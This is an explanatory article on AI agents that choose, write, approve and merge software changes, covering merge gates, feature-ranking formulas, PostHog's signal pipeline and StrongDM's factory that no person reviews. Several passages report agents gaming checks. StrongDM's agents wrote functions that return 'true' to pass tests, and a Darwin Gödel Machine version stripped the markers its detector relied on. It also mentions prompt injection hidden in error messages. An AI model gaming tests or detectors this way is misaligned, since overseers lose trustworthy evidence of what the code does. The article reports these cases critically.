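# Fully AI-managed software development: agents that choose features and merge them without human review

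## What does it mean for an agent to manage software development?

In fully AI-managed software development, software agents decide what to build, in what order, and whether the result enters the product, without a person reading the code first. These coding agents are language models with tools that let them read, write, edit and run code over many steps without a person directing each one. Parts of this arrangement already exist. At Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, some low-risk changes enter a product after only automated checks. Agents that decide which features to build are far less documented, and a company can let agents merge code without letting them choose the features.

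The subject has become pressing because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. By Anthropic's count, the changes merged into its main repository (the shared store of the company's code) rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) repeats these figures. Reviewing a day's 30,000 changes for five minutes each would take more than 300 people working eight hours. However, the count includes every merge regardless of size or value, and both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the agents and GitLab sells infrastructure for storing what agents write. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude is the author of about 80% of the code the company merges.

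### From an idea to a user

Suppose a customer asks an accounting software company for a button that exports a table as a spreadsheet. Deciding whether the button is worth adding is part of feature selection, which covers fixes and removals as well as new features. Turning the customer down is also feature selection, and in most companies it is more common than agreeing. The next step is scheduling, which means deciding the order, timing and resources for the work. The company might add the button before or after fixing a slow-loading page, and might assign it one engineer or three agents and a computing budget.

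Somebody then has to specify the feature. "Add an export button" leaves open which file format the button produces, whether the file includes hidden columns, and whether a junior clerk may export salaries. A specification settles these questions in writing, and whoever writes the code decides by default whatever it leaves out.

The code is stored in a repository, which holds the program's files and a record of every past change. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* compares such a system to Google Drive, but for program code instead of documents. A developer or an agent works on a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes that waits for checks and approval. GitLab calls this a merge request. Merging adds the proposed changes to the main codebase, and releasing them to users is a separate, later step.

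Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the program with the proposed change, runs automated tests and applies fixed rules of style and safety. GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* describes CI as a tool for questions with a yes-or-no answer. A test can press the export button and count the rows in the file. A reviewer, either a person or an agent, still has to check for problems the test can't detect, such as a confusing label on the button, and judge whether the change does what somebody wanted.

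Reviewing a change produces findings, but permitting it is a separate decision, called approval. The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* reported that when Anthropic first offered its review agents to customers, as a research preview, they commented on pull requests but left approval to the developer. In November 2026 the company launched Claude Ship, which includes an agent that approves changes within limits that each team writes into a file in its repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Such a file is an approval policy, a written rule for which changes an agent may approve and which need a person's approval.

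Several settings enforce the policy. Code owners are the people or teams whom the repository lists as responsible for particular files. For example, the finance team might own every file that handles salaries. Branch protection prevents a change from merging into the main branch until it meets certain conditions, such as passing the tests and getting approval from two reviewers. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* also describes rules that require an approval based on a security scanner's results. The merge gate is the full set of checks and approvals that a change must pass.

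A repository's settings can allow changes to merge without human approval, even if nobody intended that. Anthropic warns in its training material on AI and pull requests that requiring a set number of approvals does not guarantee that any come from a human, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the total. It recommends requiring review from code owners. A company should therefore check its settings before claiming that a second person approves every change.

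Once a change satisfies the gate, a person can merge it, or a setting called auto-merge can do so immediately. Busy repositories add a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the newest main branch with the change applied. This catches pull requests that pass their tests separately but break the program together, as when one adds an export button that calls a function named "total" and another renames that function. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a merge queue, as the Japanese technology outlet @IT reports in its summary of an October 2026 company post. On Anthropic's main repository, thousands of changes merge in parallel, and a queue that locks the whole repository no longer works. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* reports that the company concentrates there on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and that Claude repairs the conflicts that parallel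 merging causes.

The button is now in the codebase, but customers don't have to see it yet. A feature flag is a switch that turns merged code on or off for users without a new release. On the Claude Code team, new behaviour usually goes behind a flag to Anthropic's own staff first, then to a channel for people who want the latest version, then to the stable channel. Changing a flag can have consequences that no merge gate catches, because nothing is merged. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recounts a late-evening message about roughly 44 tests that had stopped running on a new service. Claude found that the cause was a flag somebody had switched on that morning.

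If the export button turns out to leak salaries, the team can withdraw it in several ways. Switching off the flag is the quickest. A revert undoes the change in the codebase. The share of merged changes that teams later revert is called the revert rate, and it is a common measure of how often mistakes get past a merge gate. A rollback returns the running product to an earlier version. None of these recovers a spreadsheet that a clerk has already downloaded. Removing the button can also be an ordinary product decision, made years later because hardly anyone uses it. This is feature selection again, with the added difficulty that the few people who do use the button will complain.

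The full process consists of selecting, scheduling, specifying, writing, reviewing, approving, merging, releasing and removing a feature, in that order. A person or an agent can do any of these steps.

### Four different claims

When people say software was built without humans, they may mean that nobody wrote the code, that nobody read it, that nobody approved it, or that nobody chose what to build. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

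Writing the code is the easiest part to hand over to an agent. In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who had merged 259 pull requests in thirty days. Claude had written every line, but Cherny merged the changes under his own name. By July 2026 Claude was doing some of the merging too. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, noted that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works inside the messaging service Slack, merged 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. The percentage doesn't show who requested the changes or who approved them.

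Human reviewers vary in how closely they read code. The seven engineers who built Anthropic's new system for storing code now review the intent of each change and no longer go through it line by line, as @IT reports. A codebase could also have a human approval logged for every change without anyone having read the code. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that about half of developers say they do not check AI-generated code, because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. The article gives no details of the survey, so the proportion deserves some caution, though the behaviour is plausible.

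The Claude Code team has gone further and dropped human approval for its lowest risk tier. Changes in this tier, such as edits to documentation, need only pass the automated reviews. People are still indirectly involved. They approved these changes in advance, without seeing them individually, when they wrote the rule that defines the tier. Under the team's norm, whoever lands a change is also responsible for it.

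Choice is the hardest of the four to define, as a case from Anthropic shows. A customer had misread the documentation of one of the company's data services, which seemed to imply that a certain access key would retrieve usage data for two subscription plans. A product manager asked Claude Tag whether a fix was already under way, and Claude Tag opened a pull request with the correction. The review agent found nothing to block it, a documentation reviewer signed off, the approval agent approved it, and the change merged that evening. Help Net Security, which relays the story from Anthropic, does not specify whether the documentation reviewer was a person. No person wrote the correction. Whether a person chose it depends on whether one reads the manager's question as a request for a fix. But Claude Tag acted after a customer complained and a manager asked a question, which is different from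 surveying a product and deciding what it lacks.

Unattended merging is older than AI-managed development. Most programs depend on libraries that other people maintain, and for years bots such as Dependabot and Renovate have checked for new versions and opened pull requests to adopt them. Many teams let the smaller updates merge automatically once the tests pass. Elastic, a search software company, has about 500 actively updated dependencies in its core services, and estimates that keeping them current by hand could take hundreds of engineering hours a week. When such an update merges automatically, nobody in the company has written, read, approved or chosen it. Yet few people would say that the bot manages the product, because it follows one fixed rule (take the new version) and the library's new code usually comes from people elsewhere.

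Even a rule this narrow lets in unexpected changes. GitHub points out that dependencies often change their behaviour without the jump in version number that is supposed to signal it. In one of GitHub's demonstrations, an agent compared a tool's help text from day to day and found a new, undocumented option before the maintainers had noticed it. An agent with authority over features would choose from a far wider range of changes than a version bot, with no equivalent of the version number to guide it.

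Under full delegation, the strict sense of fully AI-managed development, all four claims routinely hold at once. Agents select, schedule, write, approve and merge changes, and no person reviews any change before it is merged.

### Shapiro's levels and the dark factory

The best-known scale of automation in programming stops short of that. Dan Shapiro, an American entrepreneur, published it in January 2026 and based it on the levels of driving automation. Conffab's *The Five Levels* (2026) reproduces his opening, in which he says he had watched dozens of companies try to use AI on their code. The scale has six levels, numbered zero to five. The table follows the summaries by Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, and by the developer James Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

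| Level | Shapiro's name | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Suggests snippets | Writes the program and approves every character |
| 1 | Coding intern | Writes unimportant pieces and boilerplate | Reviews all of it |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the person | Reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Writes most of the code | Works as a full-time code reviewer |
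| 4 | Engineering team | Carries out plans for hours unattended | Agrees specifications and plans, then checks whether the tests pass |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Turns specifications into software | Supplies the specifications |

The name of the top level comes from a factory in Japan where robots build robots and nobody needs the lights on. Shapiro knew of a handful of teams working this way, each with fewer than five people. Willison had met one, which later identified itself as the AI team of the security company StrongDM, and reported that its members never look at the code. They spend their time designing the system that produces it, looking for patterns that help the agents work better and trying to demonstrate that the resulting software is sound.

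At level 5, people hand over writing and reviewing code, along with any approval that depends on reading it. They still select, schedule and specify features, and decide what counts as proof that the software works. Shapiro describes the level as "a black box that turns specs into software", and somebody has to want something before there can be a specification. Similarly, the passenger in a fully driverless taxi still gives the address. Shapiro's scale has no level for full delegation, which would be like a taxi that also decides where the passenger should go.

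Phoenix thinks the level on the scale depends on the repository, and he disagrees with the common reading that each new generation of models lifts everyone a level. In his own codebases, where strict automatic checks cover most of what could go wrong, he works at level 4, giving agents a specification at night and looking at the results in the morning. In the same week, with the same model, he drops back to level 2 in a client's old codebase with unreliable tests. This is one man's experience, and he sells a book on the subject, but his reasoning seems right as far as it goes. An agent can work unattended only to the extent that it can find out about its mistakes without a person. He adds that almost nobody has checks good enough for level 5.

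His argument also suggests why feature selection has lagged behind merging. The checks he has in mind compare a program with a definition of correct behaviour. That definition is easy to write for the export button, which should export the right rows, in the right format, for the right users. But the tests in the repository can't show whether the button was worth building, because that depends on customers.

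## How would an agent choose and schedule features?

To choose features, an agent would have to collect evidence about customers, turn it into candidate tasks, estimate each task's value and cost, and rank them. It would then check which tasks depend on others, assign the work, and stop or drop tasks that go badly. Software already exists for each of these steps, but it handles repairs better than new features.

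### Turning complaints and errors into tasks

The evidence consists of signals such as support tickets, error logs, usage records and direct requests. PostHog, which sells tools for analysing how people use software, offers a "self-driving" product that starts from these signals. PostHog's *The self-improving loop* describes two ways of collecting them. Some pipelines each process every item in one stream, such as error reports or support tickets. Agents that the company calls scouts run on a schedule and look across the data for anything that seems to deserve attention.

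A single fault usually produces several signals, and grouping them is difficult. PostHog first compared the signals' embeddings, which are lists of numbers used to measure how alike two texts are. Given an error from the checkout page, an error from the sign-up process and a Slack message complaining about sign-up, this method paired the two errors because error reports look alike, and left the message on its own. PostHog's *What if your product built itself?* describes a version in which a language model first writes a few short queries about what each signal concerns, and the software matches those queries instead. Each signal also has a weight, and when a group's total weight passes a threshold, an agent investigates the problem using the codebase and the usage data.

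Anyone who can trigger an error on a website can hide instructions to the agent in the error message, an attack known as prompt injection, so PostHog runs a classifier that drops malicious signals at the start. Such a filter would probably let through forty copies of the same honest request from one customer, which would also distort a ranking.

The candidate tasks then join a backlog, the list of work a team has yet to do. Product owners, who manage the backlog, already use AI for this. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) covers eight product owners at the software company XITASO. Seven of them use AI to refine backlog items, and some generate a large set of tasks in one step from a spreadsheet or specification.

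Backlogs also fill up with duplicates. In *GenAI-Enabled Backlog Grooming in Agile Software Projects*, Oftebro, Nguyen-Duc and Kemell (2025) built a clean-up tool around GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and tried it on a small test backlog containing 41 pairs of duplicates. With nobody checking its suggestions, the tool found 35 of the pairs and wrongly flagged 8 others. Three experienced managers working by hand found between 7 and 12 pairs each in about 25 minutes. When managers used the tool and judged its suggestions themselves, they accepted no false pairs but found only between 12 and 21 of the real ones. The study had only five testers and the numbers are rough. Still, the eight errors would matter if an agent managed the backlog without review, because merging two requests that only look alike can erase what one of the customers wanted.

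### Two ranking formulas

Product teams have long ranked features with simple formulas, and an agent can use the same ones. RICE, which the messaging-software company Intercom made popular, combines four estimates:

RICE score = reach × impact × confidence ÷ effort

Reach is the number of people a feature will affect in a set period. Impact is how much it will help each of them, usually on a scale from 0.25 (minimal) to 3 (massive). Confidence is a percentage that discounts the score when the evidence is weak, and effort is the working time. The other common formula puts a price on waiting:

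Priority = cost of delay ÷ job size

An agent could rank features by cost of delay divided by job size, a formula often called weighted shortest job first. Cost of delay is what the company loses for each week it goes without the feature, and job size is how long the work takes.

Suppose the accounting software company is considering the export button, a repair to the slow-loading page, and a new home screen panel that suggests reports to open. An agent fills in the RICE estimates as follows.

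| Candidate | Customers reached per quarter | Impact | Confidence | Effort in weeks | RICE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions panel | 8,000 | 2 | 50% | 4 | 2,000 |
| Export button | 2,000 | 1 | 80% | 2 | 800 |
| Faster page | 5,000 | 0.5 | 80% | 4 | 500 |

The panel scores highest by a wide margin. The agent gave it an impact of 2 because customers in a trial clicked twice as often with it. But suppose most of the extra clicks came from people closing the panel, or opening a suggested report and leaving it immediately. A fair impact estimate would then be 0.25, which would cut the panel's score to 250 and move it from first place to last.

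The confidence figure gives little protection. The agent had already halved the panel's score for uncertainty, and it would have ranked the panel behind the export button only if its confidence had been below 20%. Checking the results after release doesn't help either if the agent looks at the same metric, because clicks did go up.

The two formulas can also disagree when every estimate is right. Suppose the slow page costs the company $8,000 a week in lost renewals, while the missing export button costs $3,000 and the missing panel $1,000. Dividing by job size gives 2,000 for the page, 1,500 for the button and 250 for the panel, so the page now comes first. Dividing by size is meant to reduce the total loss. If one worker repairs the page and then builds the button, the company loses $32,000 over the four weeks it waits for the page and $18,000 over the six it waits for the button, for a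 total of $50,000. Doing the button first would cost $54,000.

That calculation assumes that one job has to wait for another. With three agents, the company could start all three jobs at once, and the results would then wait for whoever checks them. Job size should then include, or even consist of, the checking time. *HAIF* (2026), a set of working rules for teams of people and AI, says the most predictable planning mistake is to allow time for producing the work but not for validating it, which leads teams to either skip reviews or miss the deadline. If agents bring every job down to about a day, the effort term in RICE no longer separates the candidates, and the order depends on reach and impact, which are much harder to estimate than coding time.

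### How well can models rank?

An agent could make these estimates itself. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can estimate a task's story points, the units in which many teams measure effort, from its title and description. In some runs the model also sees five tasks from the same project as examples. An older experiment, *AI based Multiagent Approach for Requirements Elicitation and Analysis* (2024), had four models rank user stories, which are short descriptions of what a user wants. The methods included weighted shortest job first and dividing up an imaginary sum of money. On one project, GPT-3.5 favoured two stories about data analysis, while GPT-4o favoured integrating a language model and extracting data from PDFs. These models are long out of date, but their disagreement shows that even with a set formula, the order can depend on which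 model supplies the inputs.

Models do better when the question is narrow. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) compared a model with fixed rules for ranking automatically generated issues about untested code. The model's top three choices were 50% more precise than the rules' top three, measured against annotated rankings. Issues like these can be judged largely from the code, which makes them easier to rank than features.

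The largest recent test of ranking features from customer evidence, *Enhancing User-Feedback Driven Requirements Prioritization* (Chattopadhyay, Niu and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use a language model for the ranking. It builds on an existing method that matches each candidate feature with similar app reviews. A feature scores higher when the reviews resemble it closely, express strong feelings (good or bad) and read like requests for something new. The paper improves the method by grouping features by topic, so that related features share their reviews.

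The researchers tested both methods on 94 ranking problems built from the release notes of Discord, Microsoft Word, Webex and Zoom. In one problem, the methods had to pick out the 19 features Zoom released in February 2025 from a list that also included the 52 it released in March. Choosing 19 at random would get about five right. Across the four products, about half of the old method's picks were right when it picked the correct number of features, and 57% to 64% were right for the version the researchers recommend. The methods can therefore predict to some degree what a company will release first. But Zoom released all 71 features within two months, so the test can't show whether a method would reject a bad idea. The researchers also acknowledge that strategy, regulation and technical dependencies may have influenced the release order.

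Studies from outside software give other reasons for caution. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which is about deciding who gets housing help first, notes that models' outputs change with the order of the items, the length of the list and the wording of the prompt. A company could easily test for this by shuffling its backlog and asking again. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) had five leading models divide a company's resources, with four simulated advisers who disagreed. The models almost always produced valid plans, but the more deeply they engaged with the conflicting advice, the more they hedged. An agent that hedged in the same way when funding features would give each one a little money and finish none of them well.

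Written instructions may not determine an agent's priorities either. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) asked models to rate how much they valued qualities such as safety and transparency, and then to rank user stories. The ratings and rankings often didn't match. In banking, for example, the models rated transparency highly in the abstract but gave low ranks to the stories that embodied it. A company that wants to know an agent's priorities should therefore look more at its rankings than at its stated principles.

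### Dependencies, assignments and stopping

To turn a ranked list into a schedule, an agent has to account for features that depend on others. The company can't offer scheduled exports before it has an export button. With 50 candidates there are more than a thousand trillion possible sets to release, too many to check, so researchers use search algorithms that look for good sets within a budget. These algorithms need the dependencies as input. In May 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4.5 to find the dependencies among 50 word-processor features, where people had already identified 65 dependencies. Even with the help of the topic groups, it found only 17% of them, and only 30% of the pairs it proposed were correct. Newer models would probably do better, as would an agent that could read the code as well as one-line descriptions.

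Scheduling is fairly simple once an agent knows the dependencies. PostHog's *Implementation* explains how its software splits a large change into layers, each with its own pull request, and starts a layer only after the one below it has a pull request. Assigning the work can also mean choosing between rival solutions. *SWE-Manager* (2026) trained a small model to pick the best of several proposed repairs for problems that somebody had already decided to fix. The model chose correctly 53% of the time, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.

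The clearest experiment on scheduling is in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026), in which three teams at a digital agency each built the same web page over three two-week periods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned everything for the first team, and people planned everything for the second. For the third, the model drafted a plan and the team then had to search it for risks the model had missed. Partway through, the client asked each team to replace an animation library.

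| Measure | Model alone | People alone | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Share of actual problems foreseen | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Time to recover from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The model's plan was the cheapest, by $43. Its worst oversight was a clash between the styling framework it chose and the client's own components, and the first team lost 7.2 hours to it. The people planning for the second team had foreseen the clash and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. The experiment had only one team for each method, so some of the difference may come from the teams. The researchers also designed the third method after seeing how the first two turned out, which gave it an advantage. The client had already chosen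 the page, so the results apply to scheduling but not to feature selection.

Stopping work is the least developed step. Most tools set limits on time and effort. *brrr*, an open-source program that runs coding agents, by default allows 30 minutes to implement a task and resumes once if the agent runs out of time. Its documentation also lists a default limit of ten rounds in continuous mode. These limits control costs, but an agent can't use them to tell, halfway through a feature, that it was a bad idea. An agent also has to remember what people have turned down. PostHog warns that an agent without a memory of past work will open the same pull request every week.

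### How far existing systems go

PostHog's product covers nearly the whole sequence. After investigating a problem, an agent assigns it a priority and sorts it into one of three groups. Problems with too little evidence go back to wait for more. Those that involve a product decision go to a person's inbox. For the rest, an agent can write the change and open a pull request if the customer has switched this on and the problem meets the customer's priority threshold. A person then decides whether to merge it. After release, the software checks whether the metric the change targeted has moved and feeds the result back in as a new signal.

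PostHog has a commercial reason to make this sound impressive, and in June 2026 its *Inbox* still labelled the product an open beta. Its engineers acknowledge that an agent given a vague report such as "onboarding is broken" will change something anyway, so they spend much of their effort detecting problems that are too vague to act on. PostHog also tells customers, "You choose where the product goes next."

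Ziccardi, in *An agent opened this pull request. Nobody asked it to*, describes a similar arrangement at his company, Voyfai. One agent monitors the running product for slowdowns and errors and writes tickets, a second reproduces each problem and proposes a fix, and a third handles routine review comments. A person approves and merges the changes. Ziccardi eventually wants to remove that person from routine changes, but for now he uses their decisions to measure whether the agents solve real problems. Questions that could lead to a change in the product start with a human, and he says they will continue to.

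Other tools take their tasks from an issue tracker, where teams record bugs and requests. *brrr* fetches the issues with a particular label, skips any that depend on unfinished work, and has an agent choose among the rest. The agent writes the change, other agents review it, and the program opens a pull request. The agent can choose only from issues that a person has already labelled as worth doing.

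An agent named Bob goes further by merging some of its own pull requests. It submits 20 to 40 a month, according to *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), a post published under the agent's own name. Bob can merge a pull request only if it passes the automated tests and a review by a separate AI tool, and changes only certain kinds of file, such as tests, internal scripts and Bob's own task records. Changes to the documents that instruct Bob always need Erik, the person who works with it. The first pull request to go through the full process took about 45 minutes from submission to merge. Erik has warned about what he calls the "ants" problem, in which the agent produces many small changes instead of one that matters. The repository is Bob's own workspace, and no customer depends on it. The post doesn't explain how Bob picks its tasks, so it provides little evidence about how agents choose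 features.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, selected and made changes to its own code. Each new version took a test built from real software bugs, and higher-scoring versions were more likely to become the starting point for further changes. Over 80 rounds the score rose from 20% to 50%. People chose the test but not the individual changes, and a product has no test that measures its usefulness so directly. The agent also sometimes exploited the measure used to score it. When the researchers tried to reduce false claims about having used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector relied on.

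There appears to be no public account of a company letting agents both choose the work and merge it in a commercial product. The nearest case is probably the documentation fix at Anthropic, which merged the same evening but began with a manager's question. At PostHog and Voyfai, agents find the work and people handle merging. Those agents mostly choose repairs, where the product is plainly failing to do what somebody intended, while people still decide what it should do. Bob merges its own changes, but not in a commercial product.

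### What more code has led to

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that a company can avoid choosing features by building them all, even now that code is easy to produce. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's records of who had adopted which AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

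The researchers attribute the drop to the stages people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equal and carry equal weight in a single stage, then at this elasticity even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by at most 26%.

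The study didn't observe agents that can merge and release their own work, so it doesn't show whether they would sharply increase the output of useful software. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, a September 2026 summary for MIT Sloan, that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for unattended agents because those agents can't release software directly.

The figures on use are more relevant to choosing features. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new applications in Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall from mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. A growing share failed to reach a modest audience. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether many of the extra apps were poor or customers had not yet found them.

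These findings make it doubtful that a shortage of code was the main thing keeping useful software from people. If it wasn't, an agent that builds more without choosing better would mostly add features that few people use. But the findings don't show that developers chose the wrong things to build, let alone that an agent would choose better or worse. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses. A new feature in an established product also already has an audience, unlike a new app.

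### Should a company delegate the choice?

An agent can read far more evidence than a product manager. One traditional ranking method compares every pair of candidates. For a backlog of 50, that means 1,225 comparisons on value alone, which few teams have the patience to make. An agent can also respond sooner. In Ziccardi's example, a service gets slower after an update but stays within its limits, so no alarm goes off. An agent prepares a fix before any engineer has looked at the problem.

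Small requests may benefit the most from letting agents choose features. When three customers want an export button, a manager may spend more time discussing it than an agent would spend building it, so the request sits in the backlog for years. A company could reasonably let an agent accept small requests, as long as it accounts for the work of maintaining what the agent builds.

Much of what makes a feature worth building never reaches the backlog. Suppose the accounting company's directors have privately decided to stop serving freelancers. The agent sees hundreds of freelancers asking for a simpler invoice and ranks that feature first. Writing the strategy down would help, but companies often work out their strategy by arguing over particular features. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, separates agreeing on what to build from verifying the result, and automating verification doesn't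 settle what to build.

An agent can also miss the needs of people who leave no data. The older ranking method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out to improve gives a priority of zero to any feature that matches no reviews. Grouping features by topic reduces this problem only for features that resemble something reviewers already discuss. Usage data contains almost nothing about a blind customer who couldn't get past the sign-up page, or a business that looked at the product and bought a competitor's. Human product managers overlook these people too, but they can go out and interview them, which an agent that ranks the signals it receives has no reason to do.

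The decision to remove a feature may be the hardest to delegate. Errors and requests give an agent reasons to repair or add things, but a feature that nobody uses generates hardly any signals. Keeping it still adds work, because every later change has to be compatible with it. Researchers have built a tool that recommends parts of an app to delete based on user reviews, so automation could help with removal too. But a rarely used feature can still be important. The accounting company's year-end report might have no users for eleven months and still be the reason many customers stay, and an agent that looked only at last month's usage would delete it.

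## How does StrongDM build software that no person reads?

The engineers on StrongDM's AI team decide what their software should do and leave the code entirely to agents. StrongDM sells software that companies use to control who can access their databases, servers and other systems. Justin McCarthy, the company's co-founder and its chief technology officer at the time, started the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. The following February, McCarthy (2026) published their method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* and reduced it to two rules: people must not write the code, and they must not review it.

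The first rule began as a hunch. In late 2024, after Anthropic updated its Claude 3.5 model, McCarthy noticed that agents on long coding tasks had started to build on their own correct work. Earlier models had accumulated errors until the program stopped working. But the new team's agents didn't get far until the team added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. One was to write a function that returns "true" whatever the input, which passes a narrow test. A function like that would let everyone into a database if it were supposed to check who may open it.

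### From a specification to working software

Work starts from what the team calls a seed. This can be a full specification, but StrongDM's *The Principles* also allows a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. The second input is a set of scenarios, each describing how a user gets something done from start to finish. For example, a new employee in the finance team might ask for the salary database, get access for a day, and lose it the next morning. According to a company post, people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Models probably draft some scenarios, since McCarthy's account includes a picture of a screen for curating "synthetic" ones.

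Agents then write the code and run it. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. Ordinary tests are stored with the code, so an agent can rewrite a test to suit the code, or write code that does nothing except pass the test. McCarthy compares the hidden scenarios to a holdout set in machine learning, which is a set of examples kept out of training to check whether a model has learned anything general. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the arrangement to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

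Simulated users work through the scenarios, and a language model judges whether each run would have satisfied a real user. A fixed test can't always judge this, because much of the team's software itself contains agents and may reach a good result by a different route each time. The coding agents receive a sample of the output and revise the code. This repeats until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

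If the team ran all these tests on the live services that the software connects to, companies like Slack or Google would limit the number of requests, charge for them, or mistake the simulated users for an attack. The team therefore built the Digital Twin Universe, a set of working copies of six services: Slack, the sign-in service Okta, the issue tracker Jira, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. With these copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in a live service.

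Agents wrote the copies too. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent the public documentation of a service's API (the commands through which other programs use it) and asked it to build a program that responds to the same commands. Taylor, who created the copies, later explained that he made them accurate by aiming for perfect compatibility with the most popular client libraries, the ready-made code for connecting to each service. Willison visited in October 2025, when the team was three months old, and saw the copies running with many simulated testers. A screenshot from the Slack copy shows invented employees, each of whom will soon need access to something, introducing themselves.

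### What a high score can hide

The team's measure of success is called satisfaction:

Satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

Suppose the team tests an access management product with 1,000 runs spread over three scenarios, then tests a revised version the same way. The numbers below are invented.

| Scenario | Runs | Satisfactory in version 1 | Satisfactory in version 2 |
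|---|---|---|---|
| New employee receives access | 600 | 594 | 600 |
| Employee borrows access for a day | 380 | 376 | 380 |
| Dismissed employee loses access | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 980 (98%) | 985 (98.5%) |

Version 2 scores higher but is a much worse product, because in 15 of the 20 dismissals, someone the company has just fired can still open its databases. Dismissals make up only 2% of the runs, so failing all of them would lower its score by only two percentage points.

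The obvious remedy is to score each scenario separately and allow no failures in the dangerous ones. The team may well do this, because its rule that the hidden scenarios must pass sounds stricter than requiring a certain average score. But StrongDM hasn't published a pass mark or said whether a severe failure counts for more than a mild one.

Testing in bulk helps find failures that are rare but random. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time. At 3,000 runs an hour, a full day gives 72,000 runs, and the fault should turn up about seven times. This only works if the runs vary in the way that triggers the fault. Even a million runs won't find a fault that occurs only when two administrators edit the same account in the same second if every scenario has at most one administrator.

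Hidden scenarios also become less informative with use. Agents that revise their code after every failed round gradually fit it to the scenarios, even if they never see them. Machine learning researchers guard against this by keeping a separate set of examples for one final check. McCarthy doesn't mention such a set in his account.

### Is behaviour enough?

The method depends on the claim that a team can establish what software does without reading its code. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares code to the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody knows how to read the weights properly, so people judge the model by how it behaves. The comparison is fair in one respect, since customers have always judged software this way. But programmers can read code, so the team is giving up evidence it could have had.

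That evidence matters most in security, because a program can work correctly for every ordinary user and still contain a hole. In an SQL injection attack, for example, someone types a database command into a box meant for a name, and a badly written program runs it. A programmer might spot the weakness in a single line of code, but a scenario exposes it only if the simulated user types such a command. One critic on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces, argues that testers don't look for these holes unless someone who understands the code guides them.

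StrongDM has a partial answer. It lists "adversarial use" among the material for its feedback loop, along with replays of past incidents and interviews with customers. The team also uses a model for security review. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running log of which models the team uses for which jobs, listed Claude Opus 5.5 in this role on 28 September. It isn't clear from the log whether the model reads the source code. If it does, the team no longer relies on behaviour alone and is claiming only that no person needs to read the code, which is easier to defend.

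Scenarios can also omit things that nobody thought to describe. The Hacker News discussion *Software factories and the agentic moment* includes a small example from the team's own website. A reader opened a picture of one of the copied services and pressed the right arrow key to see the next picture, but the site loaded the next article. A scenario in which a visitor opens a picture and looks at it would have passed. The fault is trivial, and the team may never have tested the site with scenarios, but people find many faults by doing something slightly unexpected.

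A misunderstanding is harder to catch. Suppose an agent takes "remove access when an employee leaves" to mean the end of the employee's contract, and a model writing the scenario from the same sentence reads it the same way. The software will pass, even though a dismissed employee keeps his access until his contract ends at the end of the month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) makes a related objection to using a model as the judge. A human tester's assumptions usually differ from the programmer's, and much of the value of testing comes from that difference. When similar models write and judge the software, they may overlook the same things, and adding scenarios won't fully fix that.

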